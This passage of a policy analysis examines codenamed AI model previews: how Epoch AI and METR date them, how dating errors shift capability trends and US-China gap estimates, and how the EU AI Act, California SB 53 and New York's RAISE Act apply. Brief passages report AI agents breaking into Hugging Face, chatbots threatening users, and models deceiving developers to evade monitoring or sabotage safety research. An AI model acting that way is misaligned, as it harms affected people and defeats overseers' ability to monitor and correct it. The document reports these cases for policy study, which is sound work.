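The monitoring study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found eight lasting changes, or about one per endpoint every five months. Most of them may have been changes to hardware or software rather than to the model. One confirmed case is too few to estimate how often companies replace a model without notice. The endpoints were also not a random sample of AI products, and the rate for chat apps could be quite different.

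Adding the rows together would be wrong because it can count the same model more than once. One model can appear in an arena under ten labels and then on OpenRouter under another codename, which would add 11 to the total.

### How many were ahead of the public frontier

GPT-4, which ran inside Bing for five weeks in early 2023, is the clearest case of an unannounced model well ahead of anything the public knowingly had. HappyHorse led a public ranking in spring 2026, but only for video. gpt2-chatbot may have been slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, though the evidence from its first days was mostly informal.

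There is no comparable evidence for any of the 22 OpenRouter codenames. Seven of their catalogue descriptions call the model itself "frontier" or "frontier-level", but these are product listings. Others describe models built for speed or low cost. Andromeda Alpha was a small model for understanding images, and Crouton Alpha's description calls it "lightweight". Some previews were probably weaker than the products that followed. According to OpenRouter, Polaris Alpha was GPT-5.1 with its reasoning effort set to minimal, and Sherlock Dash Alpha was Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. But few of the 22 had a careful independent test while anonymous, so a small lead could have gone unnoticed.

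Arenas have probably hosted more unreleased models that were briefly ahead of the public leader. Singh and colleagues note that an experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI overtook it on 20 November, and Google regained the lead with another Gemini model a day later. They argue that a developer could hardly do this without testing several variants at once. If voters were comparing these models anonymously before their release, the arena was already serving models that would beat the public leader on the arena's ranking. The leads were small and lasted days. Only the arena and the developers know how often this happened, because the scores of unreleased models stay private.

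## Dating models in forecasting datasets

Forecasters plot models' scores against dates and extend the line. They normally use each model's announcement or release date, so a model that people could use before then appears too late on the chart. For a typical codenamed preview, the error is about a week, which hardly matters. An error of several months can change a trend noticeably, even if it affects only one model.

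### How Epoch AI dates and admits models

Epoch AI keeps a database of 3,731 AI models. Its date field records the "publication, announcement, or release date", so the dates of two models can mark different kinds of events. If the day is unknown, Epoch enters the 15th of the month. If the month is also unknown, it enters 1 July, which can be six months from the true date.

*Inclusion* requires reliable documentation that a model exists before it can enter Epoch AI's database. Staff aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but others can take months. The criteria do not mention anonymous models. Each entry goes under the model's best-known name, which for an anonymous model is usually the name it gets at launch.

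The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that a model needs at least four benchmark scores to be included, which few anonymous models get in a week. The scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026 include at least four models that once had codenames on OpenRouter, all listed under their launch names and launch dates.

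| Model | Codename and listing date | Date in the index | Difference | Frontier progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Quasar Alpha, 2 April 2025 | 14 April 2025 | 12 days | 0.5 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | Sonoma Sky and Dusk Alpha, 5 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | 14 days | 0.5 points |
| GPT-5.1 | Polaris Alpha, 6 November 2025 | 13 November 2025 | 7 days | 0.3 points |
| GLM-5 | Pony Alpha, 6 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | 5 days | 0.2 points |

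The last column uses the best models' recent rate of improvement, about 14 points a year. Even half a point is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. GLM-5's 90% confidence interval, for example, runs from 144.5 to 147.9.

A preview under the developer's own name counts as a release. Epoch AI dates Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, when Google released it as a preview.

Silent changes are harder to handle. The index takes a model's best score on each benchmark, but merges results only for models with the same name and release date. This keeps dated versions apart, such as the GPT-4o models of May, August and November 2024. But if a company improves a model without giving it a new name or date, tests from before and after the change would go into one entry, and the better scores would count from the original release date. The September 2026 scores include no separate entry for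 the GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed in April 2025.

### How METR dates and admits models

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time. METR (2026) plots these horizons against release dates, so the trend does not depend on when each model was tested. If a model is tested late, the data has a gap until its result is added at its release date.

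METR publishes a result in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. METR warns that the series is not a complete record of the most capable models. In the spring of 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement.

METR would have difficulty testing an anonymous preview. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, while half of the OpenRouter previews with known dates lasted a week or less before the announcement. METR's private tasks also require a host that keeps no data, and hosts of stealth models often log every prompt.

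A model described as "public" may be available only to some users. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, when Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations. Readers can at least infer from the label "early" that the result may not apply to later versions. METR's published rules do not cover cases where a developer silently changes a model that METR has already measured.

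### How a wrong date changes a trend

Suppose a score rises in a straight line with the true first-access date t:

score = a + b × t.

If every recorded date is c months late, the recorded date is r = t + c, and the line becomes

score = a + b × (r − c).

The line keeps the same slope b but moves c months to the right. A forecaster would get the right growth rate but would predict each future milestone c months too late, if the milestone means first access.

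A growing delay does change the slope. If the delay increases by g months each month, the recorded date is r = c + (1 + g) × t. The slope falls from b to b ÷ (1 + g), and doubling times lengthen by a factor of 1 + g. If the delay rises from 0 to 3 months over a true span of 24 months, g is 3/24, or 0.125. The same progress then appears to take 27 months, and a four-month doubling time appears to be 4 × 1.125 = 4.5 months. If the delay shrinks from 3 months to 0, the progress appears to take 21 months and the doubling time appears to be 3.5 months.

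Random variation in the delays also flattens the trend line slightly. For models spread evenly over 24 months, a standard deviation of 1.5 months makes a four-month doubling time appear to be about 4.2 months.

Dating errors cannot explain the acceleration Epoch AI found, in which the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. For steady progress to look like that, 24 months of real progress would have to appear in 24 ÷ 1.9 = 12.6 months. The delay would therefore have to shrink by more than 11 months, and nothing in the known cases is close to that.

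### Weeks and months in real data

With the published scores, one can test how much a single dating error changes the trend. Epoch AI fits its recent trend to 13 reasoning models, each the highest-scoring model when it was released, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A straight line through them rises 14.18 points a year. Moving Fable 5's release date a week earlier raises the slope to 14.24 points a year.

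GPT-4's date matters more because GPT-4 is the first of ten models in the older trend and came almost a year before the second. The index dates it to 14 March 2023, but people were using it in Bing five weeks earlier. If the user in India who complained in November 2022 was talking to GPT-4, which is possible but unproven, the index's date is 111 days late.

| Date given to GPT-4 | Slope of the older trend |
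|---|---|
| 14 March 2023, the announcement | 6.4 points a year |
| 7 February 2023, the Bing launch | 6.0 points a year |
| 23 November 2022, the complaint in India | 5.4 points a year |

Using the last date would lower the slope by a sixth. It would also make the later acceleration look larger, since the earlier models would appear to have improved more slowly. However, the index's rules exclude models released before 2023.

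Companies can also announce a model long before releasing it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, 117 days later, and the released model differed from the one it had first demonstrated. The index uses the April date. With the December date, Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have been the best model when it was released, and the recent trend would fall from 14.2 to 13.1 points a year.

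Other errors can be larger than dating errors. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons, which fell by up to 20%. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% cut is equivalent to moving a model's date by 39 days, while a one-week dating error is equivalent to a change of about 4%. With the 196-day doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025, a 20% cut is equivalent to 63 days.

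### The gap between US and Chinese models

Estimates of how far China is behind the United States in AI depend on the dates given to two models, one Chinese and one American, so an error in either date can make the estimate wrong. Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day and measures the time since the best US model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. In an analysis of models released up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

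In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The estimate compared only "publicly released" models, so it excluded anonymous and internal ones. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the US lead might have collapsed much faster than expected.

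In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) put the new gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The range runs from the time since GPT-5.4 Pro, the next US model above Kimi K3 on the ECI, to the time since GPT-5.3 Codex, the next one below. The September scores also place Kimi K3 (157.3) between GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) and GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2).

Under Epoch's rule, the gap on the day Kimi K3 was released was 133 days, counted from GPT-5.4 Pro's release on 5 March. By 1 September it had grown to 180 days, because no Chinese model with a better score had appeared. The measurement date can therefore matter more than a week's preview.

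If outsiders could use the US model u days before its announcement and the Chinese model c days before, then

gap by announcement = gap by first access + c − u.

Equal delays cancel out if the analyst uses the same rule for both countries, but mixing the rules creates an error. The previews in this table are invented, and there is no evidence that either model had one.

| Dating rule | US date | Chinese date | Gap |
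|---|---|---|---|
| both by announcement | 5 March 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 133 days (4.4 months) |
| US by first access, one week earlier | 26 February 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 140 days (4.6 months) |
| China by first access, one week earlier | 5 March 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 126 days (4.1 months) |
| US by first access, three months earlier | 5 December 2025 | 16 July 2026 | 223 days (7.3 months) |
| China by first access, three months earlier | 5 March 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 42 days (1.4 months) |

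The one-point rule is another source of error. GPT-5.4 Pro is 1.22 points ahead of Kimi K3. If Kimi K3 had scored a quarter of a point more, the two would have counted as equal, and the gap at release, measured from GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, would have been 84 days, or 2.8 months. Kimi K3's 90% interval is about five points wide, so the uncertainty in its score is a much bigger problem than a short preview.

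Even a public model can have two reasonable dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 16 July as Kimi K3's release date and 27 July as the deadline for releasing its weights. Dating the model by the release of its weights could add up to 11 days to any gap measured from an earlier model's release.

Among past models, GPT-4 is the one for which unannounced use could matter most. In Epoch's older analysis, the first Chinese model to surpass it arrived in May 2024, 14 months later, which was the largest gap. Dating GPT-4 from the Bing launch would lengthen that gap to about 15 months, and dating it from the complaint in India would lengthen it to almost 18.

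Using internal release dates only for companies that publish them would make those companies look further ahead of their rivals. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners did. scaling01 used the official date, 7 April, partly because nobody knew when other companies' models had become available internally. If their trend continued, Chinese models would reach the same score 11 months after the official date, or more than 12 months after the February date.

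### Missing models, withdrawn models and shared names

Omitting a model from a dataset affects the frontier trend only if that model was the best at the time. The trend then dates that level of capability too late, by the time it takes a recorded model to match it. Mythos Preview has no official ECI score, but scaling01 estimated it at 161. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 16 days after partners got access to Mythos Preview, so omitting Mythos Preview probably dates that level about two weeks late. The estimate has a range of 158 to 166, so the error could be larger.

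Withdrawn models are more likely to stay missing because nobody can test them later. If a developer tries several anonymous versions and releases only the strongest, the dataset also omits the weaker ones. This has little effect on the frontier, but it makes the typical model look better than it was. A dataset can list a withdrawn model with an empty score field so that later researchers know what is missing.

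When several versions of a model share a name, their dates can be wrong by months. Epoch AI's older data lists DeepSeek's V3-0324 with a version release date of 24 March 2025 but a publication date of 24 December 2024, which is the original V3's date. The later scores separate the two models, at 133.1 for the original and 137.1 for the March version. Combining the March score with the December date would make DeepSeek look three months more advanced than it was.

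Ordinary mistakes can be worse. One row in the same older data dates the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 to 5 September 2024, while other rows have the right year. On the wrong date, its score of 140.4 would have put it ten points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best US model. Epoch concluded that US models had led throughout, which suggests that its analysis did not use the wrong date. A simple check for models far above the trend would catch such errors, although it might also flag a real breakthrough.

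### When a forecasting question counts a model as released

Forecasting questions need a rule for settling the outcome, and most such rules favour announced releases. The prediction market Polymarket has used similar wording for several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 3. Its rules require both that the public can use the model and that the company announces its availability to the general public. An open beta or an open waiting list counts as public access, but a closed beta or private access does not.

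Under that rule, a stealth model would not count until its developer claimed it. A market on the release of GLM-5 could not have resolved to "yes" until five days after Pony Alpha appeared, and one on GPT-4 until five weeks after the Bing launch. If a deadline fell between first access and the announcement, a trader who had correctly identified the model could still lose the bet.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. A system that met the technical criteria in secret would not resolve the question. Some prediction markets about which company has the best model use the arena's public leaderboard. The leaderboard leaves out unreleased models, so an anonymous one would not count, however many votes it won.

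Forecasting questions are easier to settle when they require an announcement, because attributions of unannounced models can be wrong. Hunter Alpha would have caused a serious dispute in a market on DeepSeek V4 if users' guesses about its developer had been enough to settle the question. But questions that require an announcement measure when companies announce their models, and forecasters may mistake the answers for evidence about when the capabilities first became available. For questions about first access, writers should specify whether release under a codename, a test in one country or partner access counts, and what proof is required. They should also allow the answer to change for a fixed period after the deadline, since developers often confirm a model a week or two later.

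### A record with separate dates

A dataset can avoid most of these problems by storing several dates and letting each user choose. The format below, shown for GPT-4 in Bing, has a separate field for each fact and allows a range where the exact date is unknown.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-4, early version; exact checkpoint unknown |
| Product and developer | Bing chat, Microsoft; model by OpenAI |
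| Region and type of access | undated trial on a small share of users, linked to the Indian tests; wider preview from 7 February 2023 |
| First access, latest possible date | 7 February 2023 |
| First access, earliest date with any evidence | 23 November 2022 |
| First outside report | of a misbehaving Bing chatbot: 23 November 2022; of GPT-4 behind it: before 14 March 2023, exact date not established |
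| Announcement | 14 March 2023 |
| Evidence | Microsoft's confirmation in March 2023; its corrected statement on the trial in 2024; archived complaint from India |
| Confidence | high for GPT-4 in Bing from 7 February; low for GPT-4 behind the November complaint |
| Last checked and changes made | date of each revision, with the old value |

The two first-access fields keep analysts from treating a possible date as a fact. An analyst can fit the trend once with each date and publish both results, which for GPT-4 are 6.0 and 5.4 points a year. The main estimate should use 7 February because the evidence for that date is strong.

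If a model is released in India in November and in the United States in February, each release needs its own entry, with the region field filled in and a link to the same version. An unannounced change also needs a new entry, even if the product's name stays the same. Its date range should run from the last test that matched the old model to the first that did not. Without evidence of a new model, the version field should record only that the answers changed.

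## Checking a find against disclosure law

An observer who finds an unannounced model may wonder whether its developer was legally allowed to keep it quiet. The most relevant laws are the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. Each requires some developers to publish or file documents about some models, often by the day outsiders get access, but none bans codenames. The observer can check a find against these laws by asking five questions in order.

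1. Does the law cover the developer?
2. Does it cover the model?
3. Does this kind of access count as deployment?
4. What did the developer have to publish or file, and by when?
5. Can an outsider see whether it did?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, that law did not require launch documents from the developer, and the observer can stop there.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
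|---|---|---|---|
| In force | duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | since 1 January 2026 | from 1 January 2027 |
| Developers | anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | anyone who trains a frontier model, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | same revenue test as California |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | more than 10²⁶ | more than 10²⁶ |
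| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Which laws applied at the time

Many past previews appeared before the disclosure laws took effect or could be enforced. Quasar Alpha appeared in April 2025, before any of the three laws applied. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.1 as Polaris Alpha that November, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were in force, but the European Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. Ox Alpha was the first new codename on OpenRouter after the Commission could issue fines. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as National Law Review notes, five weeks before Pony Alpha appeared. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, but it takes effect only in 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act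 for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so no preview has fallen under it yet.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two states' laws.

Federal policy could weaken the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order does not itself repeal any state law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California was still building on SB 53 eleven months later, when the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The federal government has also intervened over a single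 model. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) refers to a "federal suspension" of Anthropic's Mythos 5 that June. A suspension restricts access, so it doesn't give an observer a document to look for.

### Does the law cover the developer?

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a "frontier model" or begun to train one, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in that report and publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

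The act's penalty clause applies only to large developers. A start-up that deployed a frontier model under a codename without a report would break the act but would face no fine under that clause.

New York adopted the same revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. IRMI adds that the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The AI Act's reach depends on where the users are, so it can cover a company in Beijing that offers a model to Europeans.

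The company behind a codename may not be a developer in this sense. If Unbiased built Union Alpha entirely from other companies' models, it didn't train a frontier model, so SB 53 required nothing of it, regardless of how well the combination performed.

All of this depends on attributing the model to the right company. Anyone who believed Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's would have searched the wrong company's website for a report.

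### Does the law cover the model?

All three laws use the amount of computation in training as a rough guide to how dangerous a model may be. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The AI Act sets it at 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" (DLA Piper, 2025). California's SB 53 counts computation from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

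Developers rarely publish the total, but an observer who knows a model's size can estimate it. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

GLM-5.3-Flash, the model behind Ox Alpha, uses 18 billion parameters at a time. To reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Z.ai would have had to train it on about 926 trillion tokens, and even 10²⁵ would take 93 trillion. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. Training Ox Alpha on that many would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, but that would have to use about 25 times as much computation as the original training for the model to reach the threshold. Ox Alpha was therefore almost certainly outside SB 53, and the observer can stop at the second question.

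The threshold also leaves out stronger models. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

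The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on X cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so it can be compared directly with SB 53's threshold. A commenter on the Shortform guessed that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could still be above the threshold.

SB 53 does not require a launch report or a published summary of risk assessments for a Claude model below the training-compute threshold. It encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models but does not require them to. If Anthropic had trained or begun to train a model above the threshold, it would still be a frontier developer and would still need a safety framework for that model. The act would also still protect employees who report dangers, because that protection covers foundation models regardless of training compute.

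GPT-4, the clearest known case of an unannounced model ahead of the public frontier, would also have been exempt from reporting under SB 53. Epoch AI has estimated that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below SB 53's threshold but above the European one.

The AI Act also requires a copyright policy and a public summary of training data for general-purpose models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can move such a model into the stricter category if it judges the model capable enough.

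Outsiders usually have no way to check a developer's computation figure. The California Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify which developers meet them. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

### Is a free preview a deployment?

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The act sets no minimum number of users, so giving access to a single partner can count, for example when the partner builds the model into its own product.

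Suppose a large Californian developer offers an above-threshold model under a codename on OpenRouter, free for a week, and thousands of people use it. The developer could argue that this is an evaluation because it offers the model to collect feedback, logs the prompts for that reason and will soon withdraw the preview. The exclusion doesn't limit how many people can take part. Its wording also seems to refer to the developer's purpose in giving access, so users' other purposes may not matter.

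The state could reply that most of these people were using the model to write software. Every commercial chatbot collects feedback, so if collecting feedback were enough, the exclusion would cover nearly every release. Some motives for previews, such as publicity, have little to do with evaluating the model. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which include giving the public timely information.

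The state has the better argument when people use an open preview for ordinary work, especially if it lasts for months, as Big Pickle did. A developer can defend an arena test more easily, because voting on two answers is a form of evaluation. Many cases will fall between these and depend on the facts of the particular preview, so the observer should save the listing's wording, the terms of use, any request for ratings, the dates, the amount of traffic and the price.

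The same dispute could arise in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the state replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's wording. But New York may not need a court to resolve the dispute, because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

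The AI Act gives developers less leeway. Its main duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, which means first supplying it, paid or free, for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The Act exempts research and testing before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions. A free preview that Europeans can reach through a commercial platform fits the definition of placing on the market fairly well, although a developer could object that the Act defines real-world testing for complete AI systems and not for models.

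A test confined to India, like the early trials of Sydney, would not place a model on the EU market. SB 53's definition of deployment has no such geographical limit, so a Californian developer's test in India could count as deployment under that law.

### What the developer owed, and who can see it

| Document | Due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| California: transparency report | before or at deployment | the public, with permitted redactions |
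| California: summary of risks from internal use (large developers) | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU: notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | within two weeks of meeting it or learning that the model will | the European Commission |
| EU: Model Report under the Code of Practice | by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | the EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
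| EU: summary of training data | when the model goes on the market | the public |

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Only companies that signed the relevant chapter, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must produce a Model Report, which describes a model's risks and safeguards. From 2027, New York will require developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk.

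California's transparency report is the most useful of these documents to an observer. It must include the developer's website and a way to contact them, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can include all this in a longer document, such as the safety report, or system card, that many of them publish with a new model.

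If a preview counts as deployment, this duty makes anonymity difficult. The developer has to publish the report on its own website, where anyone can connect it with a model that has just appeared elsewhere. It may redact trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The list of required contents does not include the codename, so a developer might avoid identification by publishing the report under the model's future name. Readers would then have to work out that the previewed model and the one in the report are the same. The report would reveal the coming product but not necessarily who made the preview.

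The reported release date is also worth checking. If a report gives the launch day but the observer has archived answers from the same model a week earlier, the developer must explain why the earlier access was not a deployment. Showing that the preview and the launched product belong to the same model family would not be enough to prove they are the same model, because the preview may have been a different version.

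An observer can easily overlook that a public report is missing, or wrongly conclude that one is. The observer should search the developer's site under both names, look inside system cards, and save the relevant pages with a date. The observer could then fairly write, "No transparency report was on the developer's website on this date. We estimate that the model is above the threshold, but the developer has not published a figure." If a document goes only to the Commission or the Office of Emergency Services, its absence from the web does not show that the developer failed to submit it.

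Incident reports are also confidential in California, where the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Many incidents do not require a report. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. KQED explains that the duty is mostly limited to incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour.

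### Silent updates

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", even if the product keeps its old name. The act does not define "substantially". Large developers have to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough, so the observer should read the framework in force on the day of the change.

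A statistical test cannot settle this question, because answers can change even when the model has not been modified. A large gain in ability is more useful evidence, such as the jump in mathematics scores after DeepSeek's "minor" R1 update of May 2025. If a developer covered by SB 53 made a similar change without publishing a new report, an observer could reasonably ask why. The GPT-4o update that made the model excessively agreeable is a harder case. Users noticed it at once, but such a change might not count as substantial under a framework concerned with catastrophic risks.

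According to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a developer's later work on a model is generally part of the same model's life cycle, so a silent update does not usually count as placing a new model on the market. The developer must still keep its technical documentation up to date. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it must also revise its Model Report when a change undermines the report's conclusions about risk, but outsiders will not normally see either document.

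The guidelines apply a different rule when another company modifies a model. That company takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. To apply this rule to Composer 2, the observer would need to know how much training Cursor had added to Kimi K2.5.

### Complaints over missing documents and safeguards

The best-known dispute over a late safety document came before these laws applied. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was experimental. Google published one in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking voluntary safety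 commitments it made in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

Google had announced the model under its own name, but its defence was similar to one a developer might use for a codenamed preview. Calling the model "experimental" would not have been enough under SB 53, because Google would have had to show that it gave people access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

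The first prominent allegation under SB 53, made in February 2026, concerned missing safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). SB 53 makes such frameworks binding on large developers. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special protections against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

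OpenAI answered that the protections were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the model's system card had clarified it. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release, and that it could not prove the model lacked this ability. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive test for the ability. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

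The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published its framework and had released a system card with the model. Someone using an anonymous model would have had neither document to compare and might not have known which company's framework applied.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, though an outside observer can submit evidence. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) summarizes the lawsuit, which alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The summary does not mention a late transparency report.

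## What outside detection can do for international oversight

Enforcing an international agreement that limited when companies may use or release powerful models would require knowing that a model exists, who runs it, what it can do, and whether anyone used it before the permitted date. Outside observers can often establish these facts for a model with a public endpoint, but they learn much less about models that few people can access.

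| Fact | Public endpoint | Service in one country | Private partner access | Inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model exists | usually within days | if a local user notices and somebody understands | if a partner talks | no |
| Who runs it | often, from settings and token counts | the product's owner, but not always the model's developer | if a partner talks | no |
| What it can do | roughly | roughly, with help from local users | no | no |
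| Use before the permitted date | yes, for use on that endpoint | yes, but the date may be uncertain by months | no | no |

Three proposals from November 2026 show how much this matters in practice.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law for frontier developers that includes "speed limits" on AI improving itself. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. Its safety and security teams may use the model during that time, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

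Public detection could rarely reveal a breach of this rule. The wait restricts research inside the company, not release, so a model that appears on OpenRouter three days after training may be compliant. A sighting shows that the developer had finished training that version by then. But a developer that wanted to shorten the wait would claim an earlier finishing date, which a later sighting cannot disprove.

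The wait would often end before outsiders saw the model. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. A 14-day wait from that date would have ended on 10 March, four weeks before selected partners got access. A 90-day wait would have ended on 25 May, before Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public in June. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, so a 90-day wait from then would have ended at least ten weeks before the Bing launch.

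Another part of Amodei's plan is much easier to check from outside. According to Parekh, governments or licensed testers could block a model's release. If a blocked model then appeared under a codename, observers could find the endpoint but would have no earlier answers from the model to compare with its output. The official testers would have those answers, so they could send the same prompts to the endpoint and use a two-sample test to judge whether it was probably serving the blocked model.

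### The Paris Call and the UN framework

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Its text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), describes rapid alert systems as essential. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of better arrangements for sharing information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadline for alerts, so a late one would break no clear rule. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA has complained that the document lacks teeth.

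Observers could establish when an incident visible from outside happened, such as a chatbot threatening its users or an agent attacking another company's servers. A government could then cite that date when asking why it wasn't warned. The observers could not tell whether the developer had sent an alert, because companies and governments may exchange alerts confidentially.

The companies also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. OpenAI and Mistral, which have both run codenamed previews, signed the declaration. Another undocumented preview from either would be hard to reconcile with that promise. But none of the nine companies is Chinese, so the declaration does not bind the developers behind most of OpenRouter's codenamed models from 2026.

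The UN proposal is at an earlier stage. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

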